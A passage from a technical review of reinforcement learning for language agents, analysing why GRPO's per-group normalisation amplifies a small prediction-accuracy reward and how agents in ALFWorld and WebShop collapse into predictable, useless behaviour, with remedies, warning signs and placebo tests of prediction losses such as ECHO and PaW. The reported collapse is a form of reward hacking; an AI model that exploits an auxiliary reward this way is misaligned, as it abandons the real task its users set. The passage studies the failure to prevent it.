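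Over a whole episode, the bonuses add up to the final potential minus the starting one. If the potential is zero in every state where an episode can end, the total is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy that starts there gets the same total, so the bonuses can't change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They also proved that any other kind of bonus for moving between states may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the final potential has to be zero because no later step can subtract what the last one added.

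In Wang's experiments, the final score could be anything from 0 to 1. It depended on what the agent wrote and which action it chose, both of which changed during training, so the state alone did not determine it. Two agents in front of the same open cabinet could have scores of 1 and 0 because one had predicted its contents and the other had not.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) shows that a potential that depends only on the state lowers the value of every action in that state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. If the potential also depends on the action, it lowers some values more than others, and the agent has to add the difference back when it chooses an action. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), other researchers have extended the theorem to potentials that change over time. In experiments in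 *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023), agents with a potential that depended on actions struggled to learn efficient policies, even though the extra reward went to the best actions.

The theorem also assumes that an agent is trained to maximize its total reward. Wang's training instead treated each step as a separate example with its own accuracy reward. Suppose an agent scores 0.4, 1.0 and 0.4 on three consecutive steps. The second step earns 0.06 for the rise and the third loses 0.06 for the fall, so the two rewards cancel out over the episode. But training still reinforces the second action for its predictable result and discourages the third, without counting the later fall against the second.

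This also explains why an agent would stay in a blank room where its accuracy reward is zero. Zero is the highest possible reward, and the agent gets it at every step it stays because its predictions are perfect. Going somewhere less predictable would earn it a negative reward on the way.

### Why a smaller coefficient does not help

The earlier GRPO example showed that a tiny accuracy bonus can produce full-sized advantages when every rollout in a group fails. A short derivation shows why reducing λ doesn't prevent this. Let sᵢ be the total change in prediction score over rollout i, and ignore invalid actions for now. The rollout's reward is then

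Rᵢ = C + λsᵢ

where C is the shared task reward. The group's mean is C + λs̄ and its standard deviation is λσₛ, where s̄ and σₛ are the mean and standard deviation of the prediction totals. The advantage is therefore

Aᵢ = λ(sᵢ − s̄) / (λσₛ + ε) ≈ (sᵢ − s̄) / σₛ

The coefficient λ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. For example, a group of four failed rollouts with prediction totals of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0 has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.374.

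| Prediction total | Reward when λ = 0.1 | Reward when λ = 0.001 | Advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | −0.53 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.001 | +1.60 |

The constant ε was 0.000001 in these experiments. For this group, λ would have to fall to about 0.000003 before ε halved the advantages. Setting λ to zero removes the effect.

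If one of the four rollouts succeeds and earns 10, the standard deviation rises to about 4.3, and a difference of 0.1 in accuracy reward changes the advantage by only 0.023. In the group where all four fail, the same difference between the first and last rollouts changes the advantage by 2.67.

Groups in which every rollout fails push the agent towards predictable behaviour, which leads to fewer successes and so to more all-fail groups. In a run with eight rollouts per group, the share of all-fail groups rose from 50–60% early in training to 100%. In agents that kept solving tasks, it fell to about 25%.

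The advantages in Wang's runs were larger than those in the table, reaching 5 to 9 in either direction. Four rollouts alone can't produce such values. If the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by n − 1, the largest possible advantage among n values is (n − 1)/√n, or 1.5 when n is 4. (The advantages in the table would then be −0.93, −0.46, 0 and +1.39.) But the software pooled up to 200 steps from the four rollouts, which raises the limit to about 14. A single step with an unusual change in accuracy could therefore get a very large advantage.

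### Testing the explanation

The formula implies that runs with different coefficients should behave alike. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, and all three runs collapsed. Changing the group size didn't prevent the collapse either. With 4, 8 and 16 rollouts per group and the same total number of rollouts, success first reached zero at updates 85, 135 and 80.

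The penalty for invalid actions complicates this evidence, because it also varies within all-fail groups. If 17% of an agent's actions are invalid, as for the healthy agent in the replay, the penalty has a standard deviation of about 0.038. With λ at 0.01, the accuracy reward's standard deviation can't exceed 0.01, so the penalty may have had the larger effect in that run until the agent learned to avoid invalid actions. Wang acknowledges that comparing coefficients cannot separate the two effects, and relies instead on the fact that agents with the same penalty but no accuracy reward never collapsed.

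Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, found the same cancellation in a different setting. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 30 competition mathematics problems, rewarding attempts whose answer matched the majority's. A bonus of at most 0.05 favoured some of these matching attempts over others, based on how the model's uncertainty varied as it wrote. When all the attempts agreed, only the bonus differed between them, and GRPO scaled that difference up to the size of a full reward signal.

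The model trained with the bonus didn't collapse, and its average accuracy on four benchmarks was 2.08 percentage points higher than without the bonus. Training lasted only two passes through the problems, so a slower failure might not have had time to develop. Still, amplifying a small reward isn't always destructive. The effect depends on what the agent can do to earn the reward, and a model answering a fixed mathematics problem can't move to a place where outcomes are easier to predict.

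### Interventions that prevented the collapse

If the explanation is right, the agent should keep solving tasks when any one ingredient is removed. The next table gives results for the four-billion-parameter model on the same 140 games, each from a separate training run.

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no accuracy reward | 42.9%, 40.7%, 48.6% |
| Standard GRPO, accuracy reward | 0.7%, 0.0% |
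| No division by standard deviation, accuracy reward | 52.9% |
| No division by standard deviation, no accuracy reward | 57.9% |
| All-fail groups dropped, accuracy reward | 40.7% |
| Accuracy reward normalised separately and capped | 27.9%, 32.1% |

Without the division, accuracy advantages in all-fail groups stayed near 0.1 and the agent kept solving tasks. Its prediction accuracy was between 49% and 64%, short of perfect. But the accuracy reward brought no visible benefit. The agent trained without it scored five points higher, a gap well within the uncertainty of a 140-game test. On a second set of games, from ALFWorld's unseen split, the two agents scored 40.7% and 44.3%.

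Removing the division seems to have helped even without an accuracy reward, since 57.9% is almost 14 points above the average for standard GRPO. But on the unseen games, the gain was only about two points. The effect also varies in other studies. On Countdown, a number puzzle, *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 85% without the division and 60% with it, while a three-billion-parameter model did about equally well either way. On school mathematics problems, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports that removing the division made only small differences for a one-billion-parameter model.

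Keeping the division but excluding groups with no successes from the update prevented the collapse. The agent performed slightly below the average for standard GRPO, and the filter discarded between 23% and 77% of the examples in each update.

Wang also normalised the accuracy reward separately, giving it its own advantage limited to the size of λ. The agent didn't collapse, but it did worse than an agent trained with standard GRPO and no accuracy reward. Separate normalisation still stretches tiny differences in accuracy to a fixed, though smaller, size. The accuracy advantages in this run were smaller than those in the healthy run without division, so their size alone doesn't explain the worse performance.

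The remaining interventions have no 140-game results. Wang measured them by averaging the last six checks during training, each on 32 games. These averages are good enough to detect a collapse but too noisy to rank similar agents.

When Wang withdrew the accuracy reward by reducing λ to zero during the early period of improvement, the agent kept solving tasks, with a success rate of 40.1%. When λ was reduced more slowly, the agent's performance had begun to decline by about update 57, when λ was still 0.068. It never recovered, even though λ was close to zero for about the last 30 updates.

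Removing the division after a collapse didn't restore performance either. Wang took an agent 70 updates after it first solved no tasks and trained it for 50 more updates without the division. It solved no tasks in any of the 11 checks. The amplification had stopped, but an agent that never succeeds gets no task reward to learn from.

Another run replaced the accuracy reward with random numbers that varied as much. Success fell to 23.4%, compared with 49.5% for the matching agent without the reward, but it never stayed at zero. Amplified noise alone therefore lowers success, but the agent apparently collapses only when it can raise the reward through its own behaviour.

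**Changing the training algorithm.** GiGPO, the algorithm that Role-Agent builds on, still divides by a group's standard deviation, and its agent collapsed. Three other algorithms survived:

- PPO estimates advantages with a learned value function, and its agent reached 37.5%.
- RLOO subtracts the average of the other rollouts without dividing, and reached 40.6%, compared with 44.8% without the accuracy reward.
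- REINFORCE++ divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, and reached 48.4%, compared with 55.2%.

The REINFORCE++ result narrows the cause to dividing by each group's standard deviation. A whole batch usually contains some successes, so its standard deviation stays large even when one group has none. Each result comes from a single run, so the lower scores with the accuracy reward could be due to chance.

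### Other rewards for prediction and memory

Wang suspected that the danger depends on how long a reward keeps varying within groups of rollouts, because GRPO has nothing to amplify once every rollout in a group gets the same reward. To test this, Wang tried a version that rewarded increases in accuracy but did not penalize decreases. Wang expected its effect to fade once the agent's predictions were consistently good, and so predicted beforehand that it would be safe.

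The prediction was wrong because the scores kept fluctuating after average accuracy levelled off at 92%, and every upward fluctuation earned another reward. The agent solved 32.1% of the games, about 12 points below the average without an accuracy reward. An agent could also earn this reward deliberately by alternating between bad and good predictions, but this agent's high average accuracy suggests that it rarely did so.

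Two other rewards did not cause the collapse either. One rewarded the agent for recalling earlier information correctly, and that agent solved 44.3% of the games, the same as without the reward. The other rewarded the agent for its stated confidence. The agent soon claimed to be confident every time, which made the reward constant, and its success rate was 38.6%.

Every collapse under an accuracy reward occurred with lasting variation and a signal that the agent could control. Both were also present, without a collapse, in the recall run and in the run that rewarded only increases. Wang suggests that collapse may also require some useless behaviour that earns the highest reward, such as repeating one action with a known result, but no run tested this directly.

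### WebShop and the synthetic environment

The collapse also occurred in WebShop. With 1,000 products, the four-billion-parameter agent bought a perfectly matching item in 60.0% of 200 tests without the accuracy reward and 0.5% with it. With all 1.18 million products, the figures were 28.5% and 0.5%. The agent trained with the reward never started improving in the smaller shop. In the larger one, it performed about as well as the agent trained without the reward for about 60 updates, then declined. Removing the division restored success in the smaller shop to 57.5%.

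The derivation above doesn't fully explain these failures. WebShop gives partial credit for purchases that nearly match, so no group had exactly the same task reward for every rollout. Wang argues that the task scores were sometimes still close enough for the accuracy reward to dominate. The software didn't record how much each reward contributed to the variation, so this remains a plausible guess. The accuracy reward was also larger relative to the task reward in WebShop, because the highest task score was 1 instead of 10.

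In HiddenRule-Gym, the smallest model solved 10.7% of the tasks without an accuracy reward, compared with 7.7% for random actions, so it had little skill to lose. Adding the reward under standard GRPO raised prediction accuracy to 99% within about 20 updates, but the success rate was 14.3%, not a statistically significant change.

This environment also produced the most favourable result for an accuracy reward. Wang removed the division and varied how much of the environment's hidden state the prediction form covered. Success reached 34.3% when the form captured about half of the hidden information, but was back at 10.7% when it captured 90%, probably because the predictions were too hard for such a small model. The agent without an accuracy reward had trained with the division, so some of the gain with the half-coverage form may come from removing it. Accuracy rewards may still help when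 the agent predicts facts that matter for the task and that it is able to predict.

### Early-warning signs

Since no later change revived a collapsed agent, developers would need to notice the problem early. Wang's warning rule combines three signs:

- The policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, has declined.
- Prediction accuracy is at least 95%.
- Episodes last at least 95% of the maximum length.

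No single sign is enough to show that an agent has stopped solving tasks. Entropy also fell in three healthy runs, once just before an agent's success rate jumped from 28% to 59%. High prediction accuracy could mean that the agent understands its environment, and long episodes could mean that the tasks are hard. An agent that predicts everything correctly but always runs out of time is more likely to have stopped solving tasks.

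Wang set the thresholds using four collapsed runs and then applied the rule to 14 others. It detected all three collapses among them, 73, 53 and 13 updates in advance. It also raised an alarm for one of the eleven runs that had seemed healthy, in which the agent was rewarded for stating its confidence. That agent later did somewhat worse than average on the 140 games, so the alarm may not have been entirely false. Three collapses are too few to estimate how often the rule would miss one, and Wang did not apply it to several collapsed runs that finished later.

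Developers could check more directly by measuring how much of the reward variation within each group comes from the accuracy reward. They could do this before the agent's behaviour changes, because training software calculates the two rewards separately. The share of all-fail groups is even simpler to measure, but it wouldn't have given a warning in WebShop.

### How far the result extends

The collapse is well supported, because it occurred in all eleven runs that met the conditions. The ranking of the remedies is much less certain, because most were tested in only one run, and repeated runs of the same healthy setup differed by 4 to 17 points. One researcher carried out the whole study, using one family of models and one prediction form. All eleven runs rewarded the change in accuracy, so the results don't establish what would happen if the agent were rewarded at every step for accuracy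 itself.

A stronger agent might avoid the problem by producing fewer groups in which every attempt fails, but the results on the small WebShop give reason to doubt this. The matching agent there succeeded 60% of the time, and the accuracy reward still ruined training from the start.

No direct replication or reply seems to have appeared since July 2026. The closest outside test is *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which also uses all-fail groups in ALFWorld but rewards nearly the opposite behaviour. It scores each failed rollout by the share of its steps that led to an observation the agent hadn't yet seen in that attempt, so an agent that repeats one action in one place would score close to zero.

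Yang and colleagues added this score to GiGPO, the algorithm that collapsed in Wang's study, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Success rose from 86.7% to 92.2%, but fell to 83.6% with random scores and to 78.1% with real scores assigned to the wrong rollouts. These results agree with Wang's finding that noise in all-fail groups does harm, and indicate that the division can be useful when the reward sends the agent to new places. Yang and colleagues also multiply the normalised score by 0.3 after the division, so the weight doesn't cancel. Their method stops using the score for a group once any rollout in it earns some task reward.

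### Why RWML and VAGEN did not collapse

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (RWML) uses recorded actions, so GRPO could amplify small differences between predictions but could not reinforce any action. Wang points out that RWML also scores each prediction directly instead of rewarding changes in accuracy.

VAGEN is a closer comparison because its accuracy reward does affect actions. But it computes advantages using a learned value function, as PPO does, and agents trained with PPO kept solving tasks in Wang's experiments. VAGEN's Sokoban episodes are also short, so an agent has little time to collect reward by standing still. Wang is cautious about this case because it is unclear from VAGEN's description whether it divides by a group's standard deviation.

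Role-Agent avoids the problem because every rollout in an all-fail group earns zero.

These comparisons suggest that the collapse occurs only when GRPO amplifies the accuracy reward and that reward applies to actions. Wang tested the first condition thoroughly but never isolated the second. An experiment could do so by keeping GRPO's division step but applying the accuracy reward only to the prediction tokens. If that agent kept solving chores, developers could reward accurate predictions during live rollouts without changing how GRPO normalises rewards.

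## Does prediction help more as a loss than as a reward?

A prediction loss trains the agent's network to predict what its actions caused without rewarding the actions, so GRPO has no reward for accurate predictions to amplify. Agents trained with such a loss often complete more tasks, but it is unclear whether they improve because they learn what their actions do or because almost any extra training target would help.

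### From game screens to terminal output

Shrivastava and colleagues place their method in a line of work that goes back to UNREAL, an agent that Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2017. UNREAL played Atari games and explored 3D mazes. Its network learned to earn reward, to predict whether a reward was about to arrive, and to find actions that would change parts of the screen. The last two tasks trained layers that the policy also used, even during long stretches without reward. In 2021, Schwarzer and colleagues applied the idea more directly to outcomes with self-predictive representations, training an agent to predict the features its own network would compute from the next few frames.

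*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) brought outcome prediction to language agents as a separate training stage. The agent tries its own actions and learns to predict the observations that follow. *Model What Matters* classifies this stage as a warm-up that needs no reward and comes before reinforcement learning.

### How ECHO works

ECHO, which Microsoft Research published in May 2026, puts the prediction loss inside reinforcement learning. Suppose a command-line agent runs a test script and the terminal prints an error about a missing file. ECHO adds λ times a prediction loss, L_env, to GRPO's loss, so that the network also learns to predict the error message:

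L_env = −(1/N) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

The sum runs over the tokens of the terminal's output, such as printed text, error messages and exit codes. N is the number of tokens in all of the environment's replies, including those not in the sum.

ECHO leaves out the warnings that the software running the agent adds when a command is malformed. These warnings follow fixed rules, and the model memorised them within about 60 updates, as their loss fell from about 5.6 to less than 0.05 nats per token. The loss on real output levelled off at 0.05 to 0.10 nats. Shrivastava and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to unpredictable details, such as arbitrary file names and byte counts.

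ECHO needs no extra rollouts because GRPO already computes the predictions it uses. To calculate the probability of a command, the network processes everything before it, including earlier terminal output, and predicts every next token in the transcript along the way. ECHO adds up the log losses of the predictions for terminal output, which standard training ignores.

The agent can therefore learn from failed attempts too. With the eight-billion-parameter model, often fewer than 15% of rollouts solved the task, and GRPO provides no training signal when every rollout in a group fails. The prediction loss still provides a signal from the output of every command in that group. Its targets also change as the agent improves, because the agent reaches new situations and sees new output.

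### Results on command-line tasks

Shrivastava and colleagues trained three models for 500 updates each, with and without the prediction loss. One of them, OpenThinker-Agent-v1-SFT, is a version of Qwen3-8B already trained on about 15,000 demonstrations by a stronger model. The next table gives single-attempt success rates on TerminalBench-2.0, a public set of 89 difficult tasks, and on 100 held-out tasks of the kind used in training.

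| Starting model | TerminalBench, GRPO | TerminalBench, ECHO | Held-out, GRPO | Held-out, ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.70% | 5.17% | 54.9% | 63.7% |
| OpenThinker-Agent-v1-SFT | 7.64% | 7.87% | 63.5% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.17% | 10.79% | 60.3% | 65.0% |

The agents attempted each TerminalBench task five times, making 445 attempts per model. The smaller Qwen model went from 12 successes to 23, the larger one from 23 to 48, and OpenThinker from 34 to 35. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the gain for the larger Qwen model is about 2.6 standard errors, the gain for the smaller one is about 1.2, and OpenThinker's is indistinguishable from zero. The standard errors account for random variation between attempts but not for differences between training runs.

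The gains are more consistent on the held-out tasks, ranging from 4.7 to 9.6 points across all three models. On these tasks, ECHO also brought Qwen3-8B level with the GRPO-trained OpenThinker model without using any demonstrations. On TerminalBench, it closed only half of the gap to that model. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that demonstrations also teach strategy, such as which command to try first and when to stop.

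### Predicting another model's rollouts

An agent can lower the prediction loss on its own rollouts by issuing commands with predictable results, so Shrivastava and colleagues measured that loss on 2,168 rollouts by a stronger model, Qwen3-32B.

On the held-out tasks, ECHO lowered the loss from 0.29 to 0.07 nats per token for Qwen3-8B and from 0.24 to 0.07 for Qwen3-14B. For a 100-token output, a fall from 0.29 to 0.07 raises the probability of the exact text from about one in four trillion to one in 1,100. The improvement was smaller on less familiar tasks. On OpenThoughts-TBLite, an easier set of TerminalBench-style tasks, the loss fell from 0.35 to 0.25 for Qwen3-8B.

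This is good evidence that ECHO's agents learned something general about terminal output, but weaker evidence that this knowledge made them succeed. Training with GRPO alone raised Qwen3-8B's success on the held-out tasks from 34.2% to 54.9% but barely changed its prediction loss, so an agent can get much better at these tasks without getting better at predicting terminal output.

Part of the measured prediction skill may also have little to do with actions. The model predicts each token of an output with the earlier tokens in its context, so once a file listing has begun, it can easily continue the format without using the command.

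### Training without any task reward

Shrivastava and colleagues then removed the task reward and trained their best eight-billion-parameter ECHO agent for up to 100 more updates on the prediction loss alone. The agent still issued commands and saw the results, but it received no signal about whether it had solved a task.

| Tasks | Rollouts used | Change in success |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks like those in training | All | +3.8 points |
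| PyTerm, writing Python scripts | Valid commands only | +10.0 points |
| Internal development set | Valid commands only | +5.2 points |
| OpenThoughts-TBLite | Valid commands only | −3.9 points |

These are the best changes observed for each set, so the gains are somewhat larger than at a typical checkpoint. Success on TBLite fell even at its best checkpoint. With 100 tasks per evaluation, changes of about four points in either direction could be chance, but the gain on PyTerm is harder to attribute to chance because the agent started at only about 11%.

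The filter mattered on the harder sets, where the agent often issued malformed commands or got stuck in loops. Without it, the loss could teach the network to predict its own failures. Shrivastava and colleagues suspect that performance on TBLite declined because its output gives less information about what to do next. A Python error often identifies the faulty line, whereas a system configuration task may depend on files and processes that the terminal never displays. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) similarly argues that predicting the next observation is useful when that observation contains the information needed for control, but that this information may be implicit or spread over many earlier steps.

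### Why too much prediction loss can ruin the policy

When the prediction loss had a weight of 0.2, some ECHO runs collapsed into useless but easily predicted rollouts, even though that loss does not reward the agent for choosing them. Shrivastava and colleagues say that prediction begins to compete with the policy update at high weights, but they don't establish how this competition leads to easily predicted rollouts, so the explanations below are conjectures.

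The simplest explanation is damage through shared parameters. To predict an error message, the network uses internal features that it computed while writing the command, and these features also help determine which command it writes. A large training step that improves the prediction may therefore also change the commands. If the commands become malformed or repetitive, their output becomes monotonous too, so the damage causes the predictability rather than the other way around.

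GRPO would normally correct bad commands, but once every rollout in a group fails, only the prediction loss is still moving the parameters.

Training could also get stuck on easily predicted rollouts even if nothing rewards them. While the agent's output varies, large prediction errors keep changing the network. If the agent drifts into repeating one command, the loss soon falls almost to zero and the network stops changing, so training would tend to stay there.

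Researchers could help separate these explanations by keeping the weight at 0.2 but calculating the prediction loss on another agent's recorded rollouts. Damage through shared parameters should still occur, but the trap should disappear because repeating one command would no longer make the prediction targets easier.

### When wrong targets work as well as right ones

ECHO's main comparison, between training with and without the extra loss, cannot show whether the content of the loss matters. Wang, whose agents collapsed under an accuracy reward, tested this by adding a loss to standard GRPO and varying what the agent learned to predict.

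In the basic version, the agent kept its usual task reward and had an extra training pass, weighted at 0.1, on correctly completed prediction forms. One placebo used correct forms from other steps, so they no longer matched the situation. Another filled in the forms with words that never occur in the environment, and a third replaced the forms with random words. Another control repeated the normal training on each batch. The table gives the four-billion-parameter model's success rates on 140 ALFWorld games, except in the last column, which covers games from the unseen split. Results from separate runs appear in the same cell.

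| Extra training | Success | Success, unseen games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9%, 40.7%, 48.6% | 42.1%, 37.1%, 46.4% |
| Normal training repeated | 48.6% | 39.3% |
| Correct forms | 68.6%, 57.9%, 52.1% | 65.0%, 45.0%, 39.3% |
| Correct forms from other steps | 81.4%, 67.9% | 73.6%, 66.4% |
| Forms with unrelated words | 87.1% | 71.4% |
| Random words, no form | 67.9% | 57.9% |

Training on correct forms raised average success from 44.1% to 59.5%. But training on mismatched or meaningless forms did at least as well, and the highest score came from words unrelated to a household. The gain from correct forms therefore doesn't show that agents benefit from learning what their actions cause.

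Some of the placebos' lead is probably luck. Wang also ran mismatched forms with a third random seed. That run averaged 48.9% in checks during training, close to the 51.6% of the run with the same seed and no extra loss. Over three runs each, these checks averaged 60.9% for correct forms, 61.8% for mismatched forms and 70.6% for unrelated words. The runs vary too much to show that wrong targets are better than correct ones, but they provide no evidence that correct ones are better.

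Wang concludes that the extra pass acts as a regulariser, which improves training by constraining the network rather than by adding information. Adding random noise of similar size to the updates did not help (43.2%), so the network apparently has to learn some definite text. Why learning arbitrary text would help an agent with tasks such as tidying a kitchen remains unexplained.

Che and colleagues found something similar with other training methods. Besides the ALFWorld experiment described earlier, they compared true and mismatched observations as prediction targets in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science, and in a method that trains on individual tokens, as a loss does. Across the three experiments, mismatched targets lowered prediction accuracy by 15 to 62 percentage points but changed single-attempt success by less than three points.

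In Wang's experiments with standard GRPO, the loss did far better than the accuracy reward, largely because the reward hurt performance so much. When Wang removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, agents reached 57.9% with no prediction signal, about the same as the average with correct forms under standard GRPO. No run combined the loss with this change, so it is unknown whether the loss would still help.

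### Collapse with correct targets in a larger model

The four-billion-parameter model never collapsed under the extra loss. The eight-billion-parameter model did, in two of three runs with correct forms at full weight.

| Extra training, eight-billion-parameter model | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 45.0% |
| Prediction form requested, no extra loss | 52.1% |
| Correct forms, full weight | 0%, 85.0%, 0% |
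| Correct forms, half weight | 65.1% |
| Correct forms from other steps, full weight | 79.3% |

The half-weight result and the third full-weight result come from checks during training, and the others come from the 140-game test. The first full-weight run stopped solving tasks within 20 updates and never recovered. The second also fell to zero between updates 20 and 30, but recovered and became the best run with correct forms in the study. The third reached 71.9% by update 40 but had fallen to zero by about update 85.

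GRPO's amplification of a small reward can't explain these collapses, because the runs had no accuracy reward. In the first run, the agent's responses shrank from 179 tokens per step to 36 and became almost identical. Wang's early-warning rule would have missed this failure because some episodes ended before the time limit.

The half-weight run used the same random seed as the first collapsed run, which suggests that the weight matters, as it did for ECHO. It is less clear whether correct content also makes collapse more likely. If content made no difference and full-weight runs collapsed two times in three, a single run with mismatched forms would still stay healthy a third of the time. Wang also counts the half-weight run, which lowers the probability to one in nine, but that run also had a different weight.

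If agents can get stuck producing easy rollouts, correct forms might be riskier than forms from other agents' steps. An agent that stands still sees the same thing at every step, so the correct form stops changing and the loss vanishes. Forms from other agents' steps would still vary, so the loss would keep pushing the network away from standing still. This too is a conjecture.

The gain at four billion parameters did not carry over reliably to other environments. In the smaller version of WebShop, an agent without the extra loss succeeded 60.0% of the time. Two runs with correct forms reached 63.0% and 46.0%, and one with mismatched forms reached 67.0%. In HiddenRule-Gym, the results were 10.7% without the extra loss, 17.1% with correct forms, and 15.0% with mismatched forms.

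### Tests of other prediction losses

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* that the observations in ordinary rollouts are a practical training signal for language agents.

PaW resembles ECHO but is designed to avoid training on noise. It applies the prediction loss only to the 75% of steps where the agent was least certain which action to take. It also gives the loss less weight in groups of attempts where the agent succeeds more often. The weight is 1 minus the group's average reward divided by the maximum reward, so a group in which half the attempts succeed gets a weight of 0.5.

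PaW also replaces the log loss with a loss of 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the real token. The log loss pushes that token's score up with a force of 1 − p, while PaW's loss pushes it up with a force of p(1 − p). In the three-option example, treat each observation as one token and suppose the network has learned the true probabilities. The log loss still pushes with a force of 0.94 after each visit to the random screen and 0.75 after each visit to the workshop. PaW's loss pushes with 0.06 and 0.19, so the screen no longer produces the stronger push. However, PaW's loss is lowest on average when the network puts all the probability on the most likely token. PaW limits this problem by ignoring any token to which the network already gives more than 20%.

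With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PaW raised GRPO's average success rate over three runs from 70.0% to 77.9% in ALFWorld and from 60.6% to 68.6% in WebShop. With Llama 3.2 3B, success in WebShop rose much more, from 4.0% to 62.2%. GRPO alone had almost no successes to learn from, and the prediction loss apparently helped the agent find its first ones.

When Lu and colleagues used the log loss instead, as ECHO does, success rates fell to 68.5% and 57.2%, slightly below GRPO's but within the variation between GRPO's runs. The comparison puts the log loss at a disadvantage because PaW's weight can approach 1, which is twenty times the 0.05 that ECHO normally uses and well above the level at which some ECHO runs collapsed.

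PaW's gains were measured against reinforcement learning alone, so they don't show whether the content of the observations mattered. Random words would be a poor control. A network gives a random word a very low probability, perhaps one in a thousand. At that probability, the log loss gives a nearly maximal gradient, but the gradient from PaW's loss is only a thousandth as large. Random targets would therefore hardly train the network, and we would learn little about Wang's regulariser if they failed to help. Shuffled observations would be a better control because they contain plenty of plausible text.

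The amount of training could also affect the result of such a test. Wang collected 32 rollouts per update, and Lu and colleagues collected 128. Arbitrary targets might speed up only early learning, in which case a short experiment would show a benefit that a longer one would not.

*Model What Matters*, a paper from another group, added ECHO's loss to several models and algorithms on question-answering tasks that require searching an encyclopedia. Adding the loss improved results over reinforcement learning alone in nine of 16 comparisons. The other seven all involved models with fewer than two billion parameters, while the three larger models improved every time. This fits Shrivastava and colleagues' suggestion that acting and predicting compete for capacity in small networks.

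*Model What Matters* proposes a method that did better than ECHO in all 16 comparisons. The method scores each sentence of an observation by how probable the agent's next response is given that sentence alone, and applies the loss only to the highest-scoring sentences. On questions that require several facts, a 1.7-billion-parameter model answered 18.9% correctly with GRPO, 17.7% with ECHO and 22.1% with this method. These results suggest that it matters which sentences the loss covers. But the main ablation compares selected sentences with whole observations, so it doesn't show whether the same number of randomly chosen sentences would have helped as much.

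### What the placebos imply for ECHO

Shrivastava and colleagues reported no run with shuffled or random output. Adding the loss improved their agents, but given Wang's results, the improvement alone doesn't show that knowledge of the terminal caused it. Some or all of the improvement could come from the extra training signal, whatever its content.

ECHO's results on rollouts by Qwen3-32B answer one version of this objection, because they show that the loss taught the network something about terminals, which meaningless text could not have done. They don't show whether the agent used that knowledge. Che and colleagues' models also differed greatly in what they predicted while solving similar numbers of tasks.

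The regulariser explanation fits the runs without task reward less well. Those runs used no reinforcement learning, so the loss can't have helped by steadying GRPO's updates. The effect also depended on the output, with the same procedure producing a ten-point gain on PyTerm and a decline on TBLite. If the output's content didn't matter, one would expect a smaller difference, although the two sets also contain different tasks.

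Wang's result also might not transfer, because ALFWorld's replies are short and formulaic and Wang's form covered only three facts about each one. An error message from a real program can contain exactly the information the agent needs for its next command. The training methods differ too, since ECHO adds its loss to the existing update at half the weight, whereas Wang used a separate pass. Wang accepts that finding out what caused the earlier systems' gains would require similar controls within those systems.

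### Controls that would settle the cause

The most informative control for ECHO would swap the real outputs between commands within a task, so that the agent learned, for example, to predict a file listing after running a test. The targets would still contain the same file names, formats and error messages. If agents trained on correctly paired outputs solved more tasks than agents trained on swapped ones, the difference would come from learning what each command does. If both groups improved equally, familiarity with terminal text or the extra training would be enough to explain the improvement.

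The swap should change only the prediction targets. Agents must still see the true output when they choose their next command, or the control would damage their ability to act. ECHO normally takes its targets from the transcript, so the swapped version would need a separate training pass, and the version with correct targets should then have one too. The two losses should also be weighted to produce updates of equal size, because swapped outputs are harder to predict and would produce larger updates at equal weights.

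Testing whether it matters when an agent learns to predict requires a separate control. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) trains agents on 50,000 recorded terminal rollouts before reinforcement learning begins. One version learns from actions and observations together, while another spends one pass on observations and the next on actions. Both see the same data, so a difference between them would come from when the agent learned to predict rather than how much it trained.

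Researchers could also test whether an agent uses what it has learned about the consequences of its actions. They might change what a familiar command does, let the agent observe the change during further training on the prediction loss alone, and then give it tasks where its old choice of command fails. The agent should switch commands if it uses its predictions, but not if the prediction loss had helped only as a regulariser.

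Any of these tests would need many training runs. Wang's three runs with correct forms at four billion parameters had a standard deviation of about 8 points. With that much variation, three runs per condition would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two conditions only if it were at least 19 points. Detecting a 5-point difference as reliably would take more than 40 runs per condition.
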